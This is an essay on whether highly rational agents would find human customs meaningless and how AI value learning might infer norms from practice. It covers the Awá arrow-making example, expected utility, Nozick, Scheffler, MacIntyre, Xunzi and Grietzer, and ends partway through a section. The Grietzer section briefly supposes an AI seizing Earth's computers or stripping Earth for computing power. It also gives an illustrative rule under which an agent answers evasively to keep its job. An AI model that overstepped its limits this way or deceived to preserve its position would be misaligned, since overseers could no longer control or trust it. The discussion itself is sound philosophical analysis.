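# Whether highly rational agents would find human traditions and rituals meaningless, and how values can be learned from human practice

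## The question and the terms it depends on

People in every society grow up following customs whose purpose they cannot explain, such as greetings, dress codes and ways of burying the dead. Theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that works out which action will best bring about what it wants, then takes that action. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how such customs fit with rational choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) inherited the disagreement when they set out to build machines that pursue explicit goals and learn what people value by watching what people do.

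*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system must learn to make arrows by observing men of the Awá, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. The details come from fieldwork that the ethnographers Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal carried out between 2005 and 2009 and reported in *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010).

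Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each man makes his arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, to suit his own height. The men sometimes share bamboo for the points, but they don't share arrows, and when a man dies the others bury his arrows with him. They use only dark feathers. They smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and then keep the arrows warm in the smoke unless they bundle them for storage in the rafters. They make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

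If the designer wants arrows that fly straight, the obvious policy is to have the machine copy only the steps that help. It would still smoke the shaft, since this may make the wood harder and straighter. It would drop the smoking of the feathers, the constant warming and the ban on bright colours, saving a good deal of work.

It would also be breaking the rules of the people it learned from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the one man in the village who makes his arrows differently, 2.3 metres long and with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him for it, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. Among the Awá, bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that women make for men to wear in religious rituals, and people associate them with spirits and ancestors. They also associate fire and cooking with masculinity and the divine.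 So the colour of a feather and the smoke on it have a significance that testing the arrow's flight would not reveal.

One man is weak evidence for a rule. The ethnographers also call his arrows "another sign" of his lost Awá-ness, which suggests that the villagers had other reasons for keeping their distance, so his case doesn't show how they would have treated him for the feathers alone. The mockery is stronger evidence, and so is the persistence of the craft. According to Hernando and colleagues, the Awá lost many of their traditional technologies after contact with mainstream Brazilian society began in the 1970s, yet the men kept making arrows as shotguns spread. The ethnographers conclude that neither function nor symbolism is enough to explain this, and that a man's arrows are part of his sense of who he is.

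Copying everything doesn't solve the problem for the machine either, because copying well requires knowing which features of the work matter, and to whom. The man with the long arrows is an Awá arrow-maker too, so a faithful record of Awá behaviour includes his. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to cut arrows to its own height.

### The agent

The agent that gives rise to the worry about customs is an idealisation. A *hyper-rational agent* always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and goals. Utility here is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, the agent takes each state of the world *s* that it thinks possible, multiplies the utility of what *a* would lead to in that state by the probability of the state, and adds up the results:

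$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Suppose a walker thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She rates a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes it. Her brother agrees about the chance of rain and shares her other ratings, but he rather likes rain and rates a soaking at 6. For him, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so he goes without it, and neither of them has made a mistake.

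The siblings differ only in what they want, which decision theory barely addresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that concerns how an agent's attitudes should cohere and sets aside which desires are appropriate. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) count this as a shortcoming, because a standard of rationality that leaves out which preferences are acceptable cannot by itself determine how an AI system ought to behave.

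Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it faces four standing challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable on one scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not comply with it. People don't comply with it in practice. They settle for options that are good enough and use rules of thumb, partly because many everyday decisions are too hard for anyone to compute. "Hyper-rational" therefore refers to one demanding and contested ideal, which still matters here because AI researchers have often assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will come to resemble it.

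Something has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent wants it as a means to something else. A commuter usually wants a bus ticket to get somewhere, and music for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. A family may care about its Sunday lunch for its own sake and also use it to keep in touch. An observer who noticed only the second reason might suggest a group call instead.

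### Customs, rituals and norms

A *custom*, or tradition, is a way of acting that a group passes on and that its members may follow without knowing a reason for it, such as shaking hands with the right hand. A *ritual* is a custom with a fixed form whose steps have no evident causal link to a practical result. For example, people put candles on a birthday cake, light them, sing, and have one person blow them out. The definition requires only that no link be evident, so a ritual may still have effects that its performers or observers have not noticed.

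A *norm* is a shared standard that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable and that people uphold with sanctions. A *sanction* is any social response that rewards or punishes conduct, from a frown to exclusion. Norms need not be written down. Setman and Kelly (2020) give the example of how close one may stand to another person while talking. Hardly anyone could state the distance, but most people step back when somebody stands too close, and that step is a sanction.

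Customs and norms overlap, but they are not the same. If a village always plants its beans in the same week and does not object when someone plants later, the planting week is a custom but not a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri draws a related distinction, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Norms in the Wild*. Where everyone drives on one side of the road, a driver only needs to expect that others will keep to it, since she has nothing to gain by crossing over. Where people are tempted to break a rule, they must also believe that others think they ought to follow it. In the Awá case, the mockery is evidence that the men hold each other to using dark feathers rather than merely expecting it.

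Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use *silly rule* as a technical term for an enforced rule that gives no one else a direct material benefit when followed. They chose the word "silly" to shock, but stress that such rules are not silly to the people who follow them. The rule about feathers is one of their examples.

Norms and hyper-rational choice are in tension partly because they take different forms. In *Social Norms*, the social theorist Elster (1989) says rational action follows the pattern "If you want to achieve Y, do X." The simplest norms say only "Do X" or "Don't do X", and more complex ones add a condition about what other people do. An agent that chooses actions by their results would find no goal Y stated in the norm. Elster calls this account of norms controversial. He also describes what keeps norms in place: the shame of the person who breaks one, the anger of those who see it,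 and often a further norm that requires people to punish the offender, with anything from raised eyebrows to ostracism. A hyper-rational agent would have to count these among the results of its actions.

### What "meaningless" can mean

The claim that a highly rational agent would find human traditions meaningless can mean different things. It may mean that the agent would not value a tradition, which depends on the agent's goals. It may mean that the agent could not understand the tradition, in the sense that it could not predict what people will do next or what they would count as a mistake. That depends on the agent's knowledge and skill. Or it may mean that the tradition serves no purpose, which depends on the tradition and the people around it, not on the agent.

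Someone can understand a funeral well without valuing it, or value it with little understanding. Imagine an agent that runs a florist's shop and whose only goal is the shop's profit. It might predict the town's funerals perfectly, including who will come, what they will wear and how long they will stand in silence. It would use these predictions to order the right number of lilies, but it would not care about the funerals themselves. A child at one of these funerals may badly want her grandfather's burial to go properly, yet have no idea why people are throwing earth on the coffin or what happens after that.

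Purpose is different from both. The florist might know that funerals serve a purpose by comforting the bereaved, and still not care whether anyone is comforted. People can also uphold a rule that does them little good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. An observer could easily learn to predict such a norm while the people who live under it wish it gone. The same entry warns against inferring a norm's origin from its function, because even when a norm serves some goal, that is usually not why it arose. Elster asks separately whether norms are useful to the individual and to society, and a custom could easily be useful to one but not the other.

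A practice may have a purpose even if nobody can say what it is. In passages that Jones (2017) quotes at length in *the meaninglessness of ritual*, Frits Staal, a scholar of Indian ritual, reports asking brahmins why they perform Vedic rituals, the ancient and elaborate rites of their tradition. They told him that their ancestors did it, that it was their duty, that it was good for society, and that it led to immortality. The most reliable ritualists said most consistently that they follow the rules because this is their tradition. Some of these answers name a result, but the brahmins had no single agreed purpose that would account for the details of the rite. Staal admitted that he could not have said why he was writing about the rituals. He also noticed that a man who has performed a Vedic ritual gains social and religious standing and some economic benefit, though the brahmins did not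 give this as a reason.

Staal used "meaningless" in a further sense. He held that ritual acts do not symbolise anything and that performers are absorbed in getting them right. A page from the University of Alabama summarises his view as being that the meaning comes later, often from other people. Jones, who studies Daoist ritual, adds a caveat from Poul Andersen, who observed that participants' interpretations do influence how a performance takes shape and changes over time. Staal compared ritual to dance, which need not refer to anything for people to care about it, get something out of it, or know what comes next. This dispute can be set aside here because whether a ritual symbolises anything does not settle any of those three matters.

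### Two questions

Suppose a hyper-rational agent that already has its own goals must live in the Awá village. It has to decide whether to smoke the feathers, based on what it wants, what it believes, and what will follow if it does or doesn't. The question is what reasons for action a rational agent has when it encounters customs, including those nobody can justify to it. A philosopher who rejects the expected-utility picture would add that reasons may come from another source, such as the activity the agent has joined.

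The machine in the thought experiment is in a different position because its goals are still incomplete, and its designers want to use the Awá's values to help fill them in. This approach, called *value learning*, has a machine infer what people value from evidence instead of having someone write the values down for it. A heating system does a very modest version of this when it works out from a household's adjustments that the family likes a cold bedroom. The approach is attractive because people take many of their norms for granted and could not list them if asked. Even a rule with a number in it is hard to write down in full. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, whether a car has broken the speed limit can depend on how good the visibility was and whether there were children nearby.

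Machine-learning researchers often assume that people's choices reveal their preferences. One standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function that best explains what someone did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are not the same as values, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that their choices alone don't reveal. The 402 arrows show why it is hard to infer values from customs. A man who sets out with dozens of arrows and a shotgun may want the arrows for hunting, may want to avoid mockery, or may simply be doing what a man does. All three explanations fit the same observations, but each would lead the machine to act differently once the village has moved away or everyone who would have mocked him has died.

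Answering one question would not answer the other. An agent could have excellent reasons to respect the Awá's customs but no way to find out which parts of the work the Awá would mind losing. A learner could also get every detail right, down to the smoke on the feathers, without the practice mattering to it, like the florist at the funeral.

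## Whether a utility maximiser can value a ritual for its own sake

The florist was indifferent to funerals because of its goal, not because it was maximising expected utility. A maximiser with a different goal might have cared about the funerals themselves.

### What the axioms require

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* groups these conditions as a weak ordering of options, continuity and independence.

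A weak ordering means that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences don't run in a circle. If a widow preferred white mourning clothes to grey, grey to black, and black to white, a tailor could charge her a little for each exchange and leave her in the clothes she started with. Continuity means that if the agent prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, there is some gamble between the good and the bad that it likes exactly as much as getting the middling one for sure. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% is the same in both cases.

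These conditions don't limit what an outcome can be. It can be a sum of money, the final state of the world, or a whole history, including how that state came about.

Take a daughter who is arranging her father's burial. By custom, somebody sits awake with the body through the night before. In the morning the same coffin goes into the same grave whether or not anyone sat there. She is too ill to do it herself, so she considers paying a watcher £200. She counts one unit of utility for every £100 left in her father's estate, plus five units if someone really keeps the vigil. Without a watcher the estate will hold £900, which gives a utility of 9. With one it will hold £700, which gives 12 if he stays awake and 7 if he falls asleep. Nobody will ever find out which. If *q* is the probability that he stays awake, then

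$$EU(\text{hire}) = 12q + 7(1-q) = 7 + 5q$$

This is greater than 9 whenever *q* is above 0.4, so she will hire a fairly unreliable watcher but not a hopeless one.

Her preferences satisfy every axiom. They can't be circular, because she ranks options by a single number. Continuity requires a probability at which she likes a gamble between 12 and 7 exactly as much as a certain 9, and a 0.4 chance of 12 meets this requirement. Independence holds because adding the same component to two gambles adds the same amount to the value of both. Her brother, who cares only about the final state, compares 7 with 9 and keeps the money, and his preferences are also consistent.

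The axioms do restrict how she can value the vigil. She would violate continuity if she held that no saving, however large, could justify even the tiniest extra risk of a missed vigil. People often talk about sacred duties in this way. A strict expected utility maximiser can give the vigil enormous weight, but not infinite priority over everything else. Some mathematicians have developed theories that drop continuity and use a ranked list of numbers for utility, so it is debatable whether this counts against the daughter or against the axiom.

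### Reason and goals

The idea that reason doesn't choose our goals is much older than the axioms. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that reason discovers what is true and what leads to what, while our passions determine what we want. He allowed that we may call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. If the daughter wanted the vigil only because she thought her father's soul would otherwise get lost, someone could argue her out of it by showing that this was false, but there is no such belief to correct if she wants the vigil for its own sake.

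Some philosophers think Hume was too permissive. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. His preferences may be consistent, but they seem irrational. If Parfit is right, a critic of the vigil would still have to show that caring how people treat your dead father is similar to not minding pain on Tuesdays.

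The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis could hold even if some goals are irrational in Parfit's sense. His examples include an agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

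It follows that a very intelligent agent could care about ritual for its own sake, but intelligence alone won't make it care. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses how such care arose in people. When we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we wince. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that imagining another person's feelings made them feel some of the same things. An AI has no human body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people some other way. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the part that Christian universalism played in ending most slavery, and doubt that every path history could have taken would have led people to believe in equal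 moral worth.

They are writing about kindness, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to a vigil, which depends on attachments that outlast a person's death and on a community that happened to adopt the custom of sitting up for a night. The evolutionary story is a guess, and they call it oversimplified, but the point about rationality requires only that some capable agent could come about without these attachments. The florist seems a perfectly possible example.

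It is harder to say how likely real AI systems are to lack these attachments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that raising an AI like a child wouldn't be enough, because culture's effect on us depended on the details of our brains. They think kindness is more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained on synthetic problems and on predicting human text, but they offer no measurements to support this. Someone could reply that a system trained on human writing has at least been exposed to our attachments, though it may not share them.

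### Symbolic utility

So far the vigil has mattered either for itself or for its results. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that an action can also take on utility, which he called *symbolic utility*, from something it symbolises. He made the argument in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Tanner lectures from 1991 that he developed into *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). One sign of symbolic utility is that people keep doing something after strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they supposed. He suggested that some anti-drug measures survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, whether or not they reduce it.

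He put the idea into a formula for the *decision-value* of an action *A*:

$$DV(A) = W_c \cdot CEU(A) + W_e \cdot EEU(A) + W_s \cdot SU(A)$$

SU is symbolic utility, and each *W* is the weight the agent gives to a term. CEU and EEU are causal and evidential expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal version considers how outcomes depend causally on the act, not merely what the act is evidence for. Nozick illustrates the difference with a gene that inclines people both to a certain career and to a disease. Choosing the career is evidence that you will get the disease but doesn't cause it, so only EEU would count the disease against the career. Nozick once thought it absurd to give such evidence any weight, but he changed his mind, and noted how much the Calvinists' search for signs that God had chosen them has influenced history.

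Suppose a son must give up £200 in wages to sit with his father's body. He sees no value in the vigil itself, but to him it stands for devotion to his father, which he values at 8. Sitting is worth 7 and going to work is worth 9 if we count only their causal results. If we set *W*<sub>c</sub> at 1 and assume his choice isn't evidence of anything else he cares about, sitting has a decision-value of 7 + 8*W*<sub>s</sub>, which exceeds 9 if *W*<sub>s</sub> is above 0.25. He will then sit with the body. Nozick had no theory of how large the weights should be and said he would welcome one, so the formula explains the son's choice only if we have some independent way to find the son's weights.

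So the son values the vigil neither for its own sake nor simply as a means. This affects whether he would accept a substitute. Nozick thought that a rational person would look for another symbol if the first had terrible consequences, and that reformers who abolish a symbolic policy without replacing it will meet resistance. The son might be content to plant a tree for his father instead, but the daughter would not, because she wants someone to have kept the vigil.

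Nozick had two reasons for keeping symbolic utility separate from ordinary utility. First, it may not shrink in proportion to probability. A half chance of reaching a goal needn't have half the symbolic value of reaching it, and may not symbolise it at all. Hiring a watcher who will probably doze off, for example, might express no devotion. Second, an act's meaning depends on the alternatives. Sitting up all night shows more devotion in a son who could have gone to bed than in one who was locked in the chapel. Symbolic utility therefore departs from expected utility theory, and a strict maximiser would not include it as a separate term. The standard theory is enough to account for the daughter's case.

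### Reasons of tradition

The daughter may have a reason for the vigil beyond happening to want one. In "The Normativity of Tradition", a chapter of *Equality and Tradition* (2010), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks whether a tradition can itself give people reasons to act. The University of Notre Dame's philosophy course God and the Good Life provides long excerpts on its page *Scheffler: Find Meaning in Tradition*. He begins with a dilemma. If you follow a tradition just because people did so before, you have no good reason, since otherwise everything anyone ever did would be a reason to do it again. If you follow it because of the values it embodies, your reason comes entirely from those values and not from the tradition.

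Scheffler replies with twelve considerations that fall between the two. Some would appeal to almost any agent. Shared conventions help people coordinate, settled habits save time deliberating, and a long-lived tradition may hold the wisdom of experience and make it easier to live up to a principle. A hyper-rational agent would weigh all of these as means to its ends, though saving time would matter little to an agent with unlimited time to think.

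Other considerations depend on the person. People may value a tradition as they value a cathedral. They may keep it out of loyalty to someone who cared about it, or because they grew up with it and came to share the values it represents. Scheffler distinguishes recognising that something is valuable from valuing it yourself. The florist might recognise that the tradition is valuable, but only someone who values it will treat the fact that it calls for an act as a reason to perform that act.

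The remaining five considerations concern time. We can return to a home but not to last year, so Scheffler calls us "homeless in time". He compares tradition to ordering the same coffee in the same café each morning, which sets aside a piece of each day as one's own and confirms that one is still the same person. A tradition does this over a longer period. The daughter does what others did before she was born and will do after she dies, and she joins what Scheffler calls a custodial chain, a line of people who have each preserved something they valued. These reasons would mean less to an agent that never dies or is indifferent to dying.

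Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, asks whether Scheffler's considerations explain only why people act on tradition, or also show that valuing it is rational. For a Humean, they count for an agent only if they connect with something it wants. Scheffler accepts that a tradition may give its participants reasons that outsiders don't share, so the brother who keeps his £200 needn't be making a mistake. Philosophers who deny that reasons depend on prior goals would be less ready to accept that he isn't.

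### Whether the theory still explains anything

A sceptic may object that this proves too much, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on entire histories. Even the widow who paid to go round in a circle can be consistent if "white, after giving up black" is a different outcome from "white, at the start". Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, lists how finely to distinguish outcomes among the questions that any use of the theory must answer. Without some limit on these distinctions, the claim that a rational agent could value a ritual has very little content.

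If the axioms permit an agent to care about ritual, the claim that rationality rules this out is false, even if the axioms permit everything else too.

"She maximises her utility" doesn't explain what somebody does, though, until we say what her utility function is. Then we can check what it implies. The daughter's utility function implies that she will hire a watcher who is 50% reliable and refuse one who is 30% reliable, and that she will pay even if nobody would ever know. Someone who wanted only the neighbours' good opinion would pay only when the neighbours were watching. An observer who changed the function after every surprise would explain nothing, but the same is true of any theory revised that way.

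We could also restrict which differences between outcomes count. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The widow then can't explain away her circular preferences unless she has a good reason to care what she wore before. This approach also requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which Hume thought reason could not provide. Nozick doubted that everything about an act could be included in its consequences. He pointed out that every fact about an act may appear as a consequence under some description, but it doesn't follow that a single description can include them all. His doubt counts against including symbolic meaning in outcomes, but it doesn't affect the daughter, who needs to include only one fact about the night before the burial.

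### Whether learning a custom's origin would dissolve it

Suppose the daughter discovers that the vigil began two centuries ago, when a sexton paid boys to keep rats away from the coffins, and that people only later said it honoured the dead. If she is an ideal maximiser, this changes her beliefs but not her utilities, because she assigned five units to someone keeping the vigil and none to its having a noble origin.

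Real people don't keep the origins of their values so separate from their grounds for holding them, and some philosophers think they shouldn't. Evolutionary debunking arguments use those origins to challenge those grounds. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any justification for it. Debunking arguments claim that natural selection similarly shaped our values without regard to what is really good or right. Local versions target particular values, such as the desire for retribution, and global ones target all values of a kind. Dale and Saad stress that philosophers disagree sharply about whether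 any of these arguments work.

This debunking argument works only where there is an independent truth to miss. Dale and Saad observe that nobody could debunk etiquette this way, because we already think that our attitudes settle what is polite and that different attitudes would have made different things polite. Rats are no better a guide to moral truth than a pill, so the sexton's rats should trouble the daughter if she believes that everyone everywhere owes the dead a vigil. But they give her no reason to doubt that this is how her family honours its dead.

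Even an attitude can fail by the standards of the person who holds it. Dale and Saad consider the view that moral facts are whatever would survive reflection under full information. Someone who holds this view may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but if they would give up that belief on learning how it evolved, then evidence of how it evolved counts against it. Nozick similarly said that we would no longer want to act on many symbols if we knew what gave rise to them, but that we would still want to act on others, such as romantic gestures. So whether someone would keep an attachment after reflection depends on the person and the custom, and no general argument can settle it. Proposals to align AI with what people would want if they knew more, such as coherent extrapolated volition, depend on the same uncertain prediction about what people would still value.

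What the daughter learns also matters. Learning about the rats doesn't weaken her loyalty to a father who sat up with his own father, or her place in a line of people who kept the vigil for two hundred years. If she learned instead that an undertaker had invented the vigil in 1990 to sell night-time hire of the chapel, she would lose her place in that line, and with it one of Scheffler's reasons, even if she still found the vigil beautiful.

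Dale and Saad worry that an AI could apply such arguments too widely. If its developers train it to reject favouritism towards our own species because that favouritism grew out of tribal instincts, it might also reject the importance of friends and family, a belief that has similar roots but that people may be quite right to hold. Dale and Saad recommend building systems that err on the side of changing their values too little, since a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

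Customs have accidental origins, but so do other goals. The florist wants profit only because somebody built it that way, so if an accidental origin were enough to discredit a goal, it would discredit the florist's goal of profit as well as the vigil.

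## The view that rationality consists of taking part in practices

Some philosophers hold that people acquire much of what they care about by joining activities that others have built up, and that acting rationally largely means doing those activities well. On this view, the example of the florist and the daughter gets the order wrong, because both came to the funeral with their goals already settled and then worked out what the custom did for those goals. If these philosophers are right, an agent that takes part in no customs and asks what each one is for lacks something that rational people have.

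### Goods that come only from taking part

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) defines a *practice* as a complex, socially established, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people obtain goods that belong to the activity itself. Over time they also extend what human beings can do and their idea of what is worth doing. Chess, architecture and farming are practices in this sense, but noughts and crosses, bricklaying and planting turnips are not.

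MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants sweets. He offers her 50 cents' worth for playing a game each week and another 50 cents' worth if she wins, and he plays so that winning is hard but possible. As long as the sweets are her only reason to play, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. He hopes that she will come to care about the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands. If she cheats after that, she defeats herself rather than her teacher, because she now plays for the sake of those things.

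Sweets are an *external good* of chess, as money and prestige are for adults. There are always other ways to get external goods, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for everyone else. The skill and intensity are *internal goods*. People can get them only by playing chess or a very similar game, and MacIntyre thinks that people without experience of the game can't judge them. Internal goods also tend to benefit everyone involved. When W. G. Grace found a new way to bat, he enriched cricket for everyone who cared about it.

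A utility maximiser can want internal goods. Suppose the child gets 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and each is worth 1 to her. If she wins 30% of her honest games, honest play has an expected utility of 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. Cheating gets her 2 for certain, so she cheats. If she also values an honest win at 5, honest play is worth 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8, and she stops cheating.

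Decision theory takes her preferences as given at each stage, so it describes her before and after the change but doesn't explain the change. She couldn't have aimed at the internal goods at the start, because she didn't yet know what they were. A defender of the theory could reply that people often try unfamiliar things in the hope of liking them, and that a maximiser could do the same by estimating the probability that it would like them. That seems right, but the maximiser would have to rely on chess players to tell it what it was missing.

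MacIntyre adds that beginners must accept the authority of the best standards so far. A listener who trusts her first impression of Bartók's last quartets will never learn to hear them. The standards can still change, and a practice's goals change with them. Medieval painters made icons of saints without considering whether the face resembled the real Saint Peter's. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters aimed at likeness. Rembrandt then painted likenesses that were also icons, of a kind nobody could have conceived before. If an observer had written down the goal of portrait painting in 1300 and set a machine to maximise it, the machine would have produced icons of saints rather than these later kinds of portrait.

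Mourning seems to qualify as a practice in MacIntyre's sense, though his examples don't include funerals. People do it together, they can do it well or badly, and they learn what a good wake is by attending a few. Blowing out birthday candles is probably too simple to qualify, like noughts and crosses. So his account gives an agent a reason to take some customs seriously as a participant, but offers much less guidance about the rest.

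### Ritual that shapes desire

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, made a similar argument about ritual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, he thought that people are born fond of profit and will quarrel and rob one another if they follow their inborn desires without reflection. In his view, they become good through teachers and ritual, which transform these tendencies without extinguishing them.

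Some rites mainly give form to feelings. Xunzi defended three years of mourning for a parent because grief that deep could otherwise disable people. Through other rites, people learn how to behave. At the village wine ceremony, the host fetches the guest of honour himself but lets the other guests come on their own. The guests toast one another in order of age, and at the end the host bows and sees the guest of honour out. By taking part, villagers gradually learn to respect rank and seniority without leaving anyone out, and to enjoy a feast without becoming disorderly.

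This makes it hard to judge the ceremony by whether it satisfies people's desires. A twenty-year-old who wants only to drink may find it tedious but treasure it at fifty, partly because thirty years of toasts have changed him. A hyper-rational agent advising him would have to decide which of his preferences to count, and the expected utility formula doesn't settle that.

Scholars disagree about how far ritual, for Xunzi, changes people's desires. In the discussion of the blog post *Xúnzǐ on Desire*, one scholar argues that, for Xunzi, desire does not move people to act, and ritual shapes how they seek things. On this reading, a rite trains conduct and may leave desires unchanged. That would be easier for a maximiser to accommodate, since it could treat the rite as a rule about means.

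Xunzi also kept rites that he didn't believe worked. He thought floods and eclipses simply happen, yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi (Hsün Tzu)* notes that he never proposed abolishing sacrifices or divination. He thought people should perform them without expecting results, because they belong to a system of ritual that holds society together. An agent that tested rites one at a time would probably discard these first.

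### Grietzer's argument about AI

The title of Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in the online magazine The Gradient, refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Building on MacIntyre, Grietzer argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. In his view, an action is rational because it fits a practice, meaning a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources for acting.

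Grietzer begins with good human lives, which most people hope AI will protect. Much of a good life consists of rational activity, such as working on a proof, talking frankly with a friend, or practising a backflip. If people did these things only to act rationally, the activity would become what he calls "ritualistic", but mathematicians want mathematics to advance. If the activity were only a means, it would be hard to say what good it served, since frank conversation is a large part of what is good about friendship. He concludes that people are trying to take part excellently in an ongoing practice.

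The practice itself supplies the standard of excellence. Grietzer draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that mathematics that is good in one way, such as by having an elegant proof, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways. Grietzer generalizes this into the condition that, in a practice of the right kind, actions that score highly by its standards reliably bring about more such actions later. His slogan for how practitioners behave is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone devoted to kindness tries to spread it by kind means.

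Doing something well and helping it to flourish coincide only in ordinary circumstances. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give $100 billion to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. Lurie would then help mathematics more by doing the long division than by doing his best mathematical work.

Grietzer also argues that if freedom makes a society healthier and richer, that is evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, because it belongs to a set of values that sustain one another. This reverses a common way of thinking about terminal and instrumental value, in which people may conclude from the same discovery that freedom was only ever a means to health and wealth. If he is right, learning that a wake comforts the bereaved gives nobody a reason to replace it with a more efficient source of comfort.

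Finally, Grietzer argues that an AI meant to support human practices must reason about them the way their participants do. Suppose a machine tries to maximise the total amount of excellent philosophy. It would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of classical Athens, and whether identical copies count once or many times. Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, because the "amount" of philosophical excellence means something only to a person deciding what to contribute next. Maximising also carries a practical danger. If every scientist tried to maximise belief in what she took to be the truth, some would resort to fraud, threats and bribes. When scientists promote science by doing science, ideas have to survive other people's scrutiny to spread.

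He sketches a decision rule for qualities such as honesty, which we can write as

$$V(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

Here *x(a)* is how honest the action *a* is, and *X* is the total honesty of the agent's later actions. Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. If *f* can reach 10 and *g* can reach 3, a frank answer might score 9 now and 1 for the future, 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly evasive answer that keeps the agent in a job where it can be honest for years scores 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent gives it. An outright lie with the same benefit scores 2 + 3 = 5. Because *g* is limited, no future benefit can make up for a large enough lapse now.

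This is still a sum that the agent maximises. Grietzer concedes that one can redescribe such an agent as an expected utility maximiser, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. He therefore objects to agents for whom the outcome is nearly always decisive and their own part in it hardly matters, rather than to the axioms. The daughter who hired a watcher was close to being such an agent, but someone who wants to mourn well can't pay another person to do it.

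Grietzer's example of an AI mathematician raises the question of which actions count as part of a practice. The AI is presumably doing mathematics when it searches for papers or opens a programming console, but it is less clear whether it is doing mathematics when it seizes the Earth's computers to finish a proof. Grietzer thinks practices have natural limits that exclude this, but he admits that the question is complicated. Practices also need outside support, and an AI marriage therapist on Mars might serve its clients very well by stripping the Earth for computing power. His remedy is to treat kindness, honesty and respect as practices that govern how an agent carries out every other activity. His account then relies more on those virtues than on the structure of mathematics or marriage.

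### Acting by completing patterns

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, reach a related view from psychology and computer science. They model a person as having something like a large language model in the brain, meaning a network that predicts how a sequence of words continues and that has already absorbed a culture. The person acts by *predictive pattern completion*. She takes in the situation, recalls relevant memories, and lets the network fill in what comes next. In simplified form,

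$$a_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t^{(1)}, \dots, z_t^{(K)}\big)$$

where *o* is what she observes at time *t*, each *z* is a memory or intermediate thought, *p* is the network, and *a* is the action. The formula has no term for utility.

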